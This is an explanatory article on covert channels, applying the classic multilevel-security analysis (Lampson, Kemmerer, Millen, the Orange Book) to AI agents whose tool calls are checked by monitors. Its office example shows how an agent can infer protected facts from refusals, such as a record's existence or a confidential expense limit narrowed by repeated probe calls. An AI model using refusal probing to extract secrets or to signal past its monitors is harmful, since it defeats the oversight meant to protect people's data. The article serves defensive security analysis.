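# Refused tool calls as a covert channel: what multilevel-security analysis says about AI agents

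## How can a refusal give away information?

A covert channel is a path that carries information in violation of a computer system's security policy, outside the system's ordinary means of data transfer. In the 1970s, engineers building computers for classified work found some of these channels in the errors a system returns when it refuses a request. A program that is refused a protected file receives nothing from the file, but the error itself may depend on something the program has no right to know. AI agents now work under similar controls. They request files, records and payments, a security layer refuses some of the requests, and the agent can see the refusal as it continues working.

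### Tool-calling agents and their monitors

A language model by itself only produces text. A tool-calling agent runs the model in a loop with software that acts on some of that text. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a file reader or an email sender. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside systems, specifies the format of this exchange. A server lists its tools with a name, description and input schema for each. A client program sends the model's call, for instance to `get_weather` with the argument "New York", and the server returns some content and a flag that marks whether the call failed.

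Failures normally go back to the model as well. Under the protocol, a client should show the model any error from carrying out a call, such as a travel date in the past, so that the model can correct the call and try again. The Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that extended this rule to badly formed inputs, promised a significant gain in completed tasks. Developers therefore have a reason to make errors informative, and the guide to the protocol's software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, recommends a message that names the fix. The guide's sample tool reads a note by its identifier, and if the model asks for a note that does not exist, the error lists the identifiers of all the notes that do. This is good design for a public notebook, but if the store also held notes that the model is not allowed to see, the same message would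 reveal their identifiers.

A monitor is a component outside the model that checks each tool call against a policy and allows or refuses it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a gateway outside the agent's own code that intercepts every action and checks it against fixed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another monitor, in which a second language model judges the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. When this monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in all, the system stops the agent and turns to a human. The system lets the agent continue after earlier denials because the monitor wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless calls, and a long task would rarely finish if each such mistake ended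 the session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans run this way by default from August 14, 2026.

Companies can also attach their own checks to the same agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check that returns "deny" cancels the tool call and sends the stated reason to the model. Some checks by default end the agent's turn instead and show the reason to the user, so a refusal can reach a person as well as a model.

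A refusal is any observable outcome from which an agent or a user can tell that a requested tool call did not go ahead. The agent may also learn the stated reason, the error code and how long the answer took, which together make up the denial feedback. Language models also turn down requests themselves, in their own words. Such a model refusal differs from a monitor refusal because a model can draw only on its training and what is already in its context, while a monitor may consult data the model has never seen, so its answer can reveal information about that data.

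### High, low and the covert channel

The older field began with computers that held many secrets and served people who could not all see the same ones. Under the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers and one of *The Rainbow Books*, a system is multilevel secure if it holds information of different sensitivities, serves users with different clearances at the same time, and keeps each user from information for which they lack authorization. Every program and file in such a system carries a label with two parts: a classification *c* from an ordered scale, such as confidential, secret and top secret, and a set *K* of categories, such as payroll or legal. One label dominates another when

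c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂,

that is, when its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A secret label with the category payroll dominates a confidential label with the same category, but not a confidential label with the category legal.

Access then depends only on the labels, and the policy is called mandatory because a file's owner cannot override them. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's (no reading up). It may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's (no writing down). The ban on writing down guards against the software a person runs, even though a person with a high clearance can presumably keep a secret. A text editor might contain a Trojan horse, a hidden function that misuses the user's legitimate access, and copy each secret document into a file that anyone can read. Bell and LaPadula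 (1973) laid the mathematical basis for this kind of policy in *Secure Computer Systems*, and their later reports added the rule on writing. For any two levels between which data must not flow, *high* is the protected side and *low* is the less trusted side, which must not receive information held by high.

The two rules cover reading and writing, but a program can notice other things. Jonathan Millen, a computer scientist who worked on an early secure operating-system kernel at the MITRE Corporation, had just finished proving that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when the kernel's designer explained how to get around the model. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that a high process could signal to a low process by using up the disk quota, which the low process could detect. Presumably the low process would find out when its own request for space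 failed, in which case the signal was a refusal. The episode showed that a system could obey the access rules exactly and still leak information, not that the proof was wrong.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already described covert channels. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. One of the leaks he described depends on whether a request is refused. It needs an operating system that does not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The borrowed program and a second program, run by its owner, agree on a file beforehand. To send a 1, the borrowed program opens the file for reading, and to send a 0, it leaves the file closed. The owner's program then tries to open the file for writing. An error means 1 and success means 0. With two more files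 as clocks, to mark when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, the two programs can pass a stream of any length without writing anything to a file.

Lampson classed the file trick as a storage channel and reserved the word "covert" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the load of the machine. Later usage is broader. The Orange Book defines a covert channel as any communication channel that lets a process transfer information in a way that violates the security policy. This definition covers timing channels, which work through response times, and storage channels, which work through a stored value, so it includes the refused file-open.

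Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) explains that covert channels exist because a computer contains sources of information other than the objects to which it controls access. Its example is "the very error messages that deny access to some objects". An access-control policy that denies someone an object does not by itself control what they can infer from the denial.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

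Closing every such path can take a lot of resources. Lampson noted that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could instead bound the capacity of the channels, which takes fewer. This requires a way to measure information, which Millen took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Millen treated the whole secure system as a channel, with one user's activity as the input and the responses another user sees as the output.

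The unit is the bit. An outcome that had probability *p* before it happened carries

log₂(1/p) bits.

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits. An outcome that was certain beforehand carries none, so a fully predictable refusal gives away no information.

Entropy is the average of that quantity over everything that might happen, and it measures how uncertain an observer is about an unknown X before seeing anything:

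H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A yes-or-no secret has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely. If "yes" is only 1% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, because an observer who guesses "no" would be right 99% of the time.

Mutual information is the amount by which an observation Y reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once the observer has seen Y. Let X be the secret and let Y be the monitor's answer, "allowed" or "refused". If the monitor refuses exactly when the secret is "yes", nothing remains uncertain afterwards, and the mutual information equals the whole entropy of the secret. If the monitor refuses every time, or at random, it is zero. It is also zero under noninterference, the property that what low observes would be the same whatever high did or held, so long as high's activity is independent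 of everyone else's.

Capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions of X.

Capacity is a maximum that depends on the channel, not on any particular secret. It is the right measure when a Trojan horse on the high side can choose its signals to send as much information as possible. For a secret that is merely stored in a database, such as a personnel record, the relevant measure is leakage, the fall in an observer's uncertainty about that secret, which can be far below the capacity. With the 1% secret above, a monitor that refuses exactly on "yes" has a capacity of one bit per use but leaks only 0.08 bits on average.

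The low average should not reassure anyone too much, least of all the person the record describes. In the one case in a hundred where the refusal comes, it carries about 6.6 bits, and the observer then knows the secret for certain.

### Three refusals in an office

In this example, an office agent helps an employee of a mid-sized company. It can read files, look up records, check whether an expense is allowed, and send email. The agent is cleared for ordinary internal documents. Personnel matters and certain financial settings are high, while the agent, the employee who reads its answers, and any outsider who can influence it are low. An outsider might influence it through prompt injection, which means planting text in a document or incoming email that the model then follows as an instruction. The email tool is a *sink*, a tool through which information can leave the system, so whatever the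 agent concludes from a refusal could leave the company. In one morning, the monitor refuses three of the agent's tool calls.

An agent asks to read a planning document. The monitor compares the document's label with the agent's clearance, without opening the document, and refuses. If the folder listing already showed the label, the agent could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. If labels are hidden, the agent learns that the document is outside its clearance, which may matter a little when the file name is suggestive. The refusal can also depend on the document's contents, because a program may have scanned the text and raised the label when it found the word "redundancies". Alternatively, a clerk may have marked everything in the folder confidential years ago, in which case the refusal doesn't depend on the contents. The agent can't tell these two cases apart from the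 refusal alone.

Next the agent looks up a disciplinary record under a colleague's name. The system returns "forbidden" if the record exists and "not found" if it doesn't. The record's existence is more sensitive than its contents, and either answer reveals this, even though "not found" looks like an ordinary failed search. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the same pattern in tool-calling agents. An agent that gets "permission denied" instead of "file not found" for a protected system file can infer that the file exists, and a blocked request for a salary record can reveal that there is one. Developers can easily make this mistake because the usual advice on helpful error messages leads them to distinguish the two cases on purpose.

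The last refusal comes from the expense check. The company has a confidential limit above which a claim needs a manager's approval, and the monitor refuses any amount over it. The agent submits $900 and the monitor refuses, so the limit is below $900. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample policy of this form, which lets one named user process refunds through an agent's tool only when the amount is under $500. That figure isn't marked as secret, but the accompanying text first gives the limit as "$500 or less", and a caller could find out which version the policy enforces by requesting exactly $500. Such a request is a *probe*, a tool call made to see whether the monitor will refuse it. Repeating the same lookup of the disciplinary record reveals nothing new, but with the expense check the agent can pick a new amount each time. Even without any bad intention, an agent trying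 to get the claim through may well try $600 next, and if that succeeds, the limit is at least $600 and less than $900.

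## How did multilevel-security analysts classify and find covert channels?

The Orange Book required developers seeking a B2 rating for a computer to search thoroughly for covert storage channels. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and class A1, the highest, required formal methods. The Orange Book did not prescribe a way of searching. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) later described the practice that had developed since Lampson's note. Many of its examples come from Secure Xenix, IBM's security-hardened version of UNIX, which the guide's main author, the computer scientist Virgil Gligor, had worked on.

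Analysts search for covert channels in the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. Ordinary programs use it through a fixed set of operations, such as opening a file or creating a process, and each operation returns a result or an error. If a high program's actions can change the result or error that a low program receives, there may be a covert channel.

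### Kinds of channel

By Gligor's preferred definition, a path between two programs is covert exactly when the security model forbids them to communicate. A path from a low security level to a high one is therefore harmless in a multilevel system, which allows information to flow upwards, but would be covert in a system meant to isolate the two programs completely. Gligor also held that the notion of a covert channel is irrelevant where file owners decide who may read their files.

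The guide keeps the Orange Book's division into storage and timing channels, but only for consistency. According to Gligor, "theoretically no fundamental distinction exists between them". Both kinds need a variable that the sender changes, but a timing channel also needs the receiver to have a clock. In one timing channel, two programs share a processor and a schedule. At each scheduled moment, the sender runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0. The receiver learns the bit from whether it can run at that moment, because it cannot run while the sender is running. Replacing the clock with a stored signal that marks when each bit is ready makes this a storage channel.

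A refusal can be both a storage channel and a timing channel. Gligor notes that a failed attempt to open a file takes less time than a successful one, so a receiver with a good clock could presumably tell from the delay, without the error code, whether the attempt failed. Wray (1992), a researcher at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, also described channels with aspects of both kinds and questioned the division between them.

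The division still matters in practice because a stored signal lasts, while a delay is lost unless the receiver observes it as it happens. A disk-full error, for example, may persist indefinitely, so the receiver can check for it at any time. Timing channels are also much harder to audit because they use the machine's normal activity.

A channel is noiseless if the receiver gets every bit right with probability 1, whatever other programs are doing. It is noisy if other programs can disturb the signal, as they do when they take turns on the shared processor. The sender and receiver can correct errors by adding redundant bits, but this lowers the rate at which they pass useful bits.

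Channels can also be single or aggregated. A sender and a receiver have to signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, which is why Lampson's file trick needed two extra files. If many variables are available, the sender can set a group of them before the two programs exchange these signals, so that one exchange covers many bits. Several pairs of programs can also work in parallel on different processors, and an analyst who measures each channel separately will then underestimate the total bandwidth. The Orange Book did not require developers to consider aggregation, though Gligor advised them to do so.

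### A variable and two operations

For the purpose of searching, the guide reduces every channel to a triple:

⟨variable; PAₕ, PVᵢ⟩.

The variable is inside the trusted computing base. PAₕ is the set of operations a high program can use to alter it, and PVᵢ is the set a low program can use to view it, in a way that gets around the mandatory policy. In Lampson's trick, the variable is whether a file is open for reading, and programs both alter and view it by opening the file.

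Looking up the disciplinary record in the office example has the same form. The variable is whether the record exists. The personnel department alters it by creating a record, and the agent views it by asking for the record and seeing which error comes back.

The main goal of a search is to list all the triples, which is a large task because many operations can touch the same variable. Gligor puts the number at about ten to forty for most of the channel variables in UNIX. A developer who fixes only the operation that revealed a channel may leave many others that reveal it just as well.

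### Two channels made of refusals

An upgraded directory is a directory with a higher label than the directory that contains it. Only a low program can create or remove one, because both actions change the list of contents of the low parent directory, and a high program may not write down. UNIX adds a rule of its own, which has nothing to do with security: nobody can remove a directory that still has something in it. Together, the two rules produce a channel:

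1. The low program creates an upgraded directory inside its own directory.
2. To send a 1, the high program puts a file in the upgraded directory. To send a 0, it leaves the directory empty, deleting any file that is still there from the previous bit.
3. The low program asks the system to remove the upgraded directory.
4. If the directory contains a file, the system refuses, and the low program records a 1. If it is empty, the system removes it. The low program then records a 0 and creates the directory again for the next bit.

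Neither program breaks an access rule. The high program writes only at its own level, and the low program never reads the upgraded directory. The channel is also noiseless, since the two programs can use a directory that no other program accesses.

Even without an accomplice, the low program can learn whether that directory contains any high-level files or directories by asking to remove it. A high program that asks to remove the same directory also gets a refusal, but this one doesn't reveal whether the directory is empty, because the system compares the program's label with the parent directory's and refuses without checking the contents.

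In a resource-exhaustion channel, the refusal comes from a shortage. Secure Xenix keeps an entry for each file in use in a table of fixed size, the inode table. Suppose that only one entry is free. The high program can take it by opening a file, or leave it free. The low program then tries to open a file of its own, and the attempt fails if the table is full. The steps closely match those of the directory channel, as the guide's account of each transition shows:

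| Previous bit | Bit to send | Upgraded directory | Inode table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | High creates a file; low's removal fails | High opens a file; low's attempt to open one fails |
| 1 | 1 | High does nothing; low's removal fails | High does nothing; low's attempt fails |
| 1 | 0 | High deletes the file; low removes the directory and recreates it | High closes its file; low opens a file and closes it again |
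| 0 | 0 | High does nothing; low removes the directory and recreates it | High does nothing; low opens a file and closes it again |

The low program may first have to create the shortage. In a version using the table of running processes, it starts new processes until the table is full, and the high program then deletes one of them or leaves them all. The low program tries to start another and records the bit according to whether it succeeds. Examples in the guide's appendix work similarly with a shared printer, which a program cannot attach while another holds it, and with a file system, which the operating system will not disconnect while someone is using part of it.

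The directory channel and the inode channel differ in what they reveal when the high program is honest. A refusal to remove the directory reveals that the directory isn't empty, which is a fact about protected data. A full inode table reveals only that the machine is busy, and any other program may have filled it. This is little use to someone who wants to learn a stored secret, but a Trojan horse can still fill the table deliberately to send any message.

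Successful operations can also carry signals. Many systems number new processes in order. A low program can create two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they are not, another program created a process in between. Gligor calls this an event-count channel, because the sender changes the status of a shared resource without using it up.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

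Until the early 1980s, analysts found most channels by knowing the system well and thinking of tricks. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a more systematic search that works on an English description, a formal specification or program code. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation can modify it.

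Kemmerer's worked example is a small system of processes and files with eight operations. A process must lock a file before writing to it and open the file before reading it. The lock succeeds only if the process has permission to write, nobody else has locked the file, and the file's in-use set, the list of processes that have it open for reading, is empty. In the English description, a word such as "if" usually introduces an attribute that the operation refers to, and a word such as "modify" points to one that it changes. Two of the rows and three of the columns look like this:

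| Attribute of the file | Write_File | Lock_File | Open_File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | R | R, M | R |
| In-use set | (R) | R | R, M |

The R in brackets comes from the next step, in which the analyst adds indirect references. Write_File checks whether the file is locked. Lock_File sets that attribute, but only after checking the in-use set. The result of Write_File can therefore depend indirectly on the in-use set, so the analyst adds an R to Write_File's entry for that set. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear. Otherwise, a secret could pass through an intermediate variable without showing up in the table.

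The analyst can then discard every row that does not contain both an R and an M, because a channel needs one operation to alter the variable and another to view it. In the example, five rows remain. Kemmerer goes through them and gives each reference one of four labels:

- L, if the two processes can already communicate legally;
- N, if the receiver learns nothing useful;
- S, if the sender and the receiver are the same process;
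- P, if there is a potential covert channel.

Of the 28 references in the five rows, four are marked P. One is Lock_File's check of the in-use set. A process with permission to read the file sends a bit by opening it or leaving it closed, and a process with permission only to write receives the bit by trying to lock it. This is essentially Lampson's file trick, but an analyst using the matrix can find it without having to think of it first.

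Lock_File in this system has no effect if a condition is not met, and it does not report whether it worked. The receiver has to call another operation, File_Locked, to find out whether the lock is in place. Leaving out the error message therefore does not close the channel if the receiver can check the outcome another way.

Kemmerer reports that the method revealed several channels in the design of a secure network front end, and that the developers changed the design to block or slow them. Kemmerer did not claim that the method finds every channel, and its results depend heavily on the description the analyst starts from. For instance, an English description may treat the in-use set as unlimited, while the finished program limits its size. The set can then overflow and cause an error, which creates an exhaustion channel that a matrix built from the English description could not have shown.

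Gligor reports a comparison, for three variables in Secure Xenix, between a matrix based on the reference manuals and an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The tool descriptions that developers write for language models are also informal specifications, so a matrix based on them would probably have similar gaps.

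A specification can also leave open what an operation will do. In the formal language Kemmerer used, if a specification does not state a variable's new value in some circumstances, that value may depend on anything in the system. The analyst must assume that it depends on everything and put an R in every row of that operation's column. The matrix is still valid, but it no longer narrows the search much.

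The matrix is also weak on timing channels. Kemmerer included them in the method and worked through an example in which one process varies how long another waits for the processor, but Gligor judged the matrix no better at finding them than an ad hoc look at each operation. Wray had offered a separate method for timing channels and argued that the two methods together could find every channel in a system. The guide cites an earlier version of Wray's work but still states that no accepted method for finding all timing channels existed.

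### Potential and real channels

A P in the matrix marks a suspected channel. To confirm it, the analyst has to find a scenario in which two programs could use it, including a way to start the exchange and keep the steps in order. Kemmerer wrote that finding such a scenario "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed."

Other methods produced far more false alarms than the matrix. In syntactic flow analysis, a tool reads a specification or program line by line and records where information moves. The statement `a := b`, for example, moves information from b to a, so the label of a must dominate the label of b. The tool collects these conditions, and an analyst tries to prove them, usually with a theorem prover. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, analysts could not prove 68 conditions, but only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. A similar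 tool found 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

Many of these errors arise because the tool needs a fixed label for every variable, but the proper label of an internal variable can change with the program using it. The matrix avoids this problem because it does not need labels for internal variables. However, an analyst must then rule out by hand some candidates that a tool with labels could have dismissed automatically.

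Even when the code allows an illegal flow, programs may be unable to use it. Gligor describes several ways this can happen. For example, the UNIX operations for reading and writing a file share an internal function, and some parts of it run only for a write. An analysis of the function on its own lists flows in those parts, but a program that is reading can never trigger them.

In another case, the operation changes the variable the channel relies on, but not in a way the sender can use. When a UNIX program calls `fork` to start a copy of itself, the system updates a count in its table of open files but does not add an entry. A sender therefore cannot fill the table with `fork`, though it can with `creat`, which creates a file. The state of the system also matters, because `creat` uses up one of the disk's free inodes only if the file does not exist yet.

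In 1993, analysts still had to separate real channels from potential ones by hand. This was manageable because there were typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows. One working scenario is enough to prove that a channel is real, but an analyst who dismisses a channel may only have failed to think of the right scenario.

### Interfaces and shared hardware

Once an analyst has found a real channel, the developer needs to know whether a design change could remove it. The National Computer Security Center guide calls a channel fundamental if it appears in every operating system that implements the security model, however the developer does so. Examples are the processor channel and channels through a memory connection that several processors share. A channel is specific if it appears only under a particular implementation. Examples are the upgraded-directory channel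 and channels through a shared pool of memory that programs can exhaust. The guide calls a specific channel unjustifiable if nothing justifies the design that causes it.

Class B1 was one step below the classes that required a search for covert channels. Gligor suggested that developers of B1 systems should not have to address fundamental channels, but should handle specific channels under the rules for the higher classes and eliminate unjustifiable ones.

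"Fundamental" is a somewhat strong word for the first group, because these channels depend on programs of different levels using the hardware at the same time. The guide describes a scheduler that makes the memory channels harmless by running only programs of the same level together. But if every waiting program has a different level, all the processors except one are idle.

Removing a specific channel can be just as awkward. Dividing the memory pool into a fixed share for each level closes the exhaustion channel, but memory may then go unused at one level while programs at another run short. The directory channel would disappear if the system let a low program remove a directory and everything in it, as Multics, an earlier operating system, did. But existing UNIX programs may rely on the refusal, so changing the rule could break them. If the channel stays for a reason like this, the Orange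 Book requires the developer to determine its maximum bandwidth.

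## How was a channel's capacity measured, and how much leakage was accepted?

The formal models of secure systems that existed in the 1980s could show whether information flowed from high to low, but not how fast. Millen turned to capacity for this reason. A developer who has to report a maximum bandwidth also needs to take time into account, because some signals take longer to send than others. The relevant quantity is therefore capacity in bits per second, the largest achievable ratio of information sent to time spent:

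C = max I(X;Y) / E(T),

where E(T) is the average time per signal. The Orange Book calls this quantity bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected that bandwidth already has another meaning in communication theory, the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and that capacity depends on it. In the covert-channel literature the two words usually mean the same thing.

### Counting the possible messages

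In 1989 Millen published a way to calculate this capacity for noiseless channels. It works by counting the different messages a sender could finish in a given time. Choosing one of N possible messages conveys up to log₂ N bits, so if N(t) is the number of messages that last exactly t,

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t → ∞.

Suppose that a 0 takes one second to send and a 1 takes two. The messages that last exactly three seconds are 000, 01 and 10. In general, a message lasting t seconds begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 seconds for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. The number of such messages is therefore N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), which gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for the first five seconds. As t grows, each count approaches 1.618 times the one before, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second.

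In a real channel, the time usually depends on the previous bit as well. In the upgraded-directory channel, for example, a 1 takes longer after a 0 than after another 1, because the high program first has to create a file. Millen's method represents such a channel as a graph with two states, one for each value of the last bit, and four durations:

- *a*, to send a 0 after a 0;
- *c*, to send a 1 after a 0;
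- *d*, to send a 0 after a 1;
- *e*, to send a 1 after a 1.

Each duration covers the sender's action, the receiver's action, anything the receiver must reset, and the time the processor needs to switch between the two programs. Let N₀(t) be the number of messages of duration t that can follow a 0, and N₁(t) the number that can follow a 1. The reasoning about first bits then gives two recurrences:

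N₀(t) = N₀(t − a) + N₁(t − c)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − d) + N₁(t − e).

In the long run both counts grow by some constant factor x per unit of time, so we can try N₀(t) = A₀xᵗ and N₁(t) = A₁xᵗ. Substituting these and dividing by xᵗ leaves

(1 − x⁻ᵃ)A₀ = x⁻ᶜA₁

(1 − x⁻ᵉ)A₁ = x⁻ᵈA₀.

These equations hold trivially if A₀ and A₁ are both zero, but then there are no messages. They have another solution only if their determinant is zero:

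(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵉ) − x⁻⁽ᶜ⁺ᵈ⁾ = 0.

There may be several roots, and the largest one determines the growth. Since (log₂ A₀xᵗ)/t approaches log₂ x as t increases, the capacity is

C = log₂ x, for the largest root x.

When all four durations equal T, the equation becomes (1 − y)² = y², where y = x⁻ᵀ, so y = 1/2. Then xᵀ = 2 and C = 1/T, or one bit per period T, as expected.

*Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) extended the calculation to n states. If every transition takes time T, the capacity is (log₂ n)/T. Shieh applied this to the file-creating operation `creat`, which checks three shared resources in a fixed order and returns a different error for each. A caller that receives the third error can infer that the first two resources were available. Including success, a call has four possible outcomes and can carry two bits,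 twice as much as a call that returns only success or failure. A refusal can therefore carry more information if it states its reason.

Some channels do not fit a graph with a fixed number of states. In the channel that uses process numbers, the sender can send three bits at once by creating between zero and seven processes. The time this takes roughly doubles with each extra bit, so there is a best number of bits to send at a time, which Shieh derived from the durations of the operations. The National Computer Security Center's guide gives this channel's bandwidth as 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems.

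### Two methods and a wrong figure

Tsai and Gligor had published a simpler formula in 1988:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable. Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit. Tcs is the time of one context switch, when the processor switches from one program to the other, and sending each bit takes at least two of these. The factor b accounts for the encoding and is 1 in most practical cases. The denominator is then the average of the four durations.

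The guide applies both methods to the inode-table and upgraded-directory channels of Secure Xenix. The measurements come from an IBM PS/2, with a context switch of 3 milliseconds. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing it 0.2. To send a 1 after a 0 through the inode table, for example, the high program opens a file, the low program tries to open another, and the processor switches twice, which takes 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 milliseconds. The other durations follow in the same way:

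| Bit sent | Inode table (ms) | Upgraded directory (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 after a 0 (*a*) | 18.2 | 446 |
| 1 after a 0 (*c*) | 30 | 3,056 |
| 0 after a 1 (*d*) | 18.4 | 468 |
| 1 after a 1 (*e*) | 18 | 3,026 |
| Average | 21.15 | 1,749 |

For the inode table, the Tsai-Gligor formula gives 1,000/21.15 = 47.28 bits per second. Millen's equation has the root x ≈ 1.03356 per millisecond, which gives 47.63 bits per second. The two results differ by less than 1%. Both are probably a little low, because the calculation uses 12 milliseconds for both successful and failed attempts to open a file, and failed attempts are quicker.

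For the upgraded directory, the formula gives 1,000/1,749 = 0.572 bits per second, and the guide reports 0.512 for Millen's method. The second figure must be too low to be the maximum, because two programs that send 0s and 1s in random order, equally often, already achieve 0.572 bits per second. The guide also prints the root x = 1.00051598, which satisfies the equation and gives a capacity of 1,000 × log₂ x ≈ 0.744 bits per second. This corrected capacity is 30% above the Tsai-Gligor estimate of 0.572.

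| Channel | Tsai-Gligor | Millen, as printed | Millen, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inode table | 47.28 | 47.63 | 47.63 |
| Upgraded directory | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.744 |

The methods differ because Tsai and Gligor assumed that messages contain as many 1s as 0s, while Millen allowed any code. In the directory channel, a 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 takes less than half a second. Most of the difference comes from the refusal. In Shieh's list of execution times, a refused attempt to remove a directory takes 3,020 milliseconds, and a successful one takes 180. A deliberate delay on the error could explain the slow refusal. The two programs can therefore send information faster by using a code with few 1s. With the best code, only about one signal in five is a 1. Each signal then carries about 0.73 bits instead of one, but takes just under a second on average instead of 1.75 seconds.

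According to the guide, Millen's method and the simpler formula gave results for Secure Xenix that differed by at most 20% where a 0 and a 1 took similar times. The results can differ much more if a developer delays only the refusals, because the simpler formula then understates what a good code can achieve. The guide recommends Millen's method partly for this reason and partly because an analyst has to write down a realistic sequence of steps before using it.

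### What a maximum has to assume

Under the guide's rule, an analyst calculating a channel's maximum bandwidth assumes that there is no noise, that only the sender and receiver are using the system, and that they synchronize in negligible time. Tsai and Gligor's analysis indicated that other programs could reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the kind of system and how busy it is, and a sender could wait until the machine is quiet. An analyst also can't predict how long synchronization takes, because the two programs agree on their method privately.

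The measurements also need to be repeatable so that an independent evaluator can check them. Context switches are hard to measure repeatably because each switch changes the conditions for the next one. The guide recommends running few other programs, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and using the smallest value. The analyst should also record the machine's speed, memory, cache and starting state. The amount of memory affects the result because a machine with less of it spends more time moving data to and from the disk.

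The analyst should choose the fastest operations that can alter and view the variable in an actual exchange. In Shieh's list, the UNIX operation `chsize` takes 0.4 milliseconds to extend a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink it. Only shrinking changes the number of free disk blocks, so an analyst who used the faster time for a channel based on free blocks would greatly overestimate its bandwidth. The developer might then slow the system down more than necessary. An underestimate is worse for security, since it can leave a fast channel in place.

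To approximate the combined effect of channels used together, the guide suggests setting the context-switching time to zero and, for channels used in parallel, adding their bandwidths. Shieh notes that the sum is an upper limit, because the variables may depend on each other, as the three resources checked by `creat` do.

When Shieh measured channels in operation, the bandwidths were lower than the estimates because of noise and other users' load. In many exhaustion channels, the machine slowed so much once the resource ran out that the test program could not pass any bits. For these channels, Shieh considered it enough to measure how long the system took to return the error, which still gives an upper limit on the rate. Estimates made under the no-noise rule are therefore deliberately pessimistic, and a real attacker will often achieve a lower rate.

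### The Orange Book's limits

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, gives developers three rates to compare their results with:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most environments, because many slow channels are deeply embedded in a system's design and removing them could cost a lot.
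- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should, wherever possible, be able to audit the use of the channel, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it.

By these standards, the upgraded-directory channel is acceptable, but the system should be able to audit it. The incorrect figure of 0.512 would give the same result as the corrected 0.744. The inode-table channel, at about 47 bits per second, is well above the acceptable level but not "high". The guide recommends reducing such a channel to 1 bit per second or less where possible.

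The limits are a compromise between leakage and performance. According to the guide, the exact figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". They rest on a judgement that 1 bit per second is tolerable in most places, that slowing channels further may slow the system for everyone, and that a rate close to the speed of a terminal is too high. The guide also says that nobody can set the right limits without knowing what data the system will hold and who might want it.

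Two examples in the guide show how much the right limit can vary. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 8-bit pixels. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" level, would need about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it could leak about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect a channel used for that long. The guide therefore considers even this rate tolerable, but adds that information about the images' origin may be more sensitive and need separate protection.

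The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which remains in use for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in

64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds,

which is less than 11 minutes. An attacker could then use the key for most of its lifetime, and an audit would have much less activity to detect. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, at which a key would take nearly nine hours to leak. The directory channel, which the Orange Book would accept, could leak the same key in about 86 seconds.

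The acceptable rate also depends on how far below its classification level data could leak. Under the guide, 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second would be acceptable in a system that held only secret and top secret data and could not leak anything below the secret level. The same rate would call for more caution in a system that also served users with low clearances.

Channels that depend on how programs share a processor may reach 5 to 300 bits per second on a fast workstation of the early 1990s, far more than the directory channel. But they are noisy, and ordinary programs have little control over scheduling, so an attacker might find the directory channel more practical. An audit is more likely to identify the use of a noiseless channel correctly, though, which may deter an attacker.

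### Short messages

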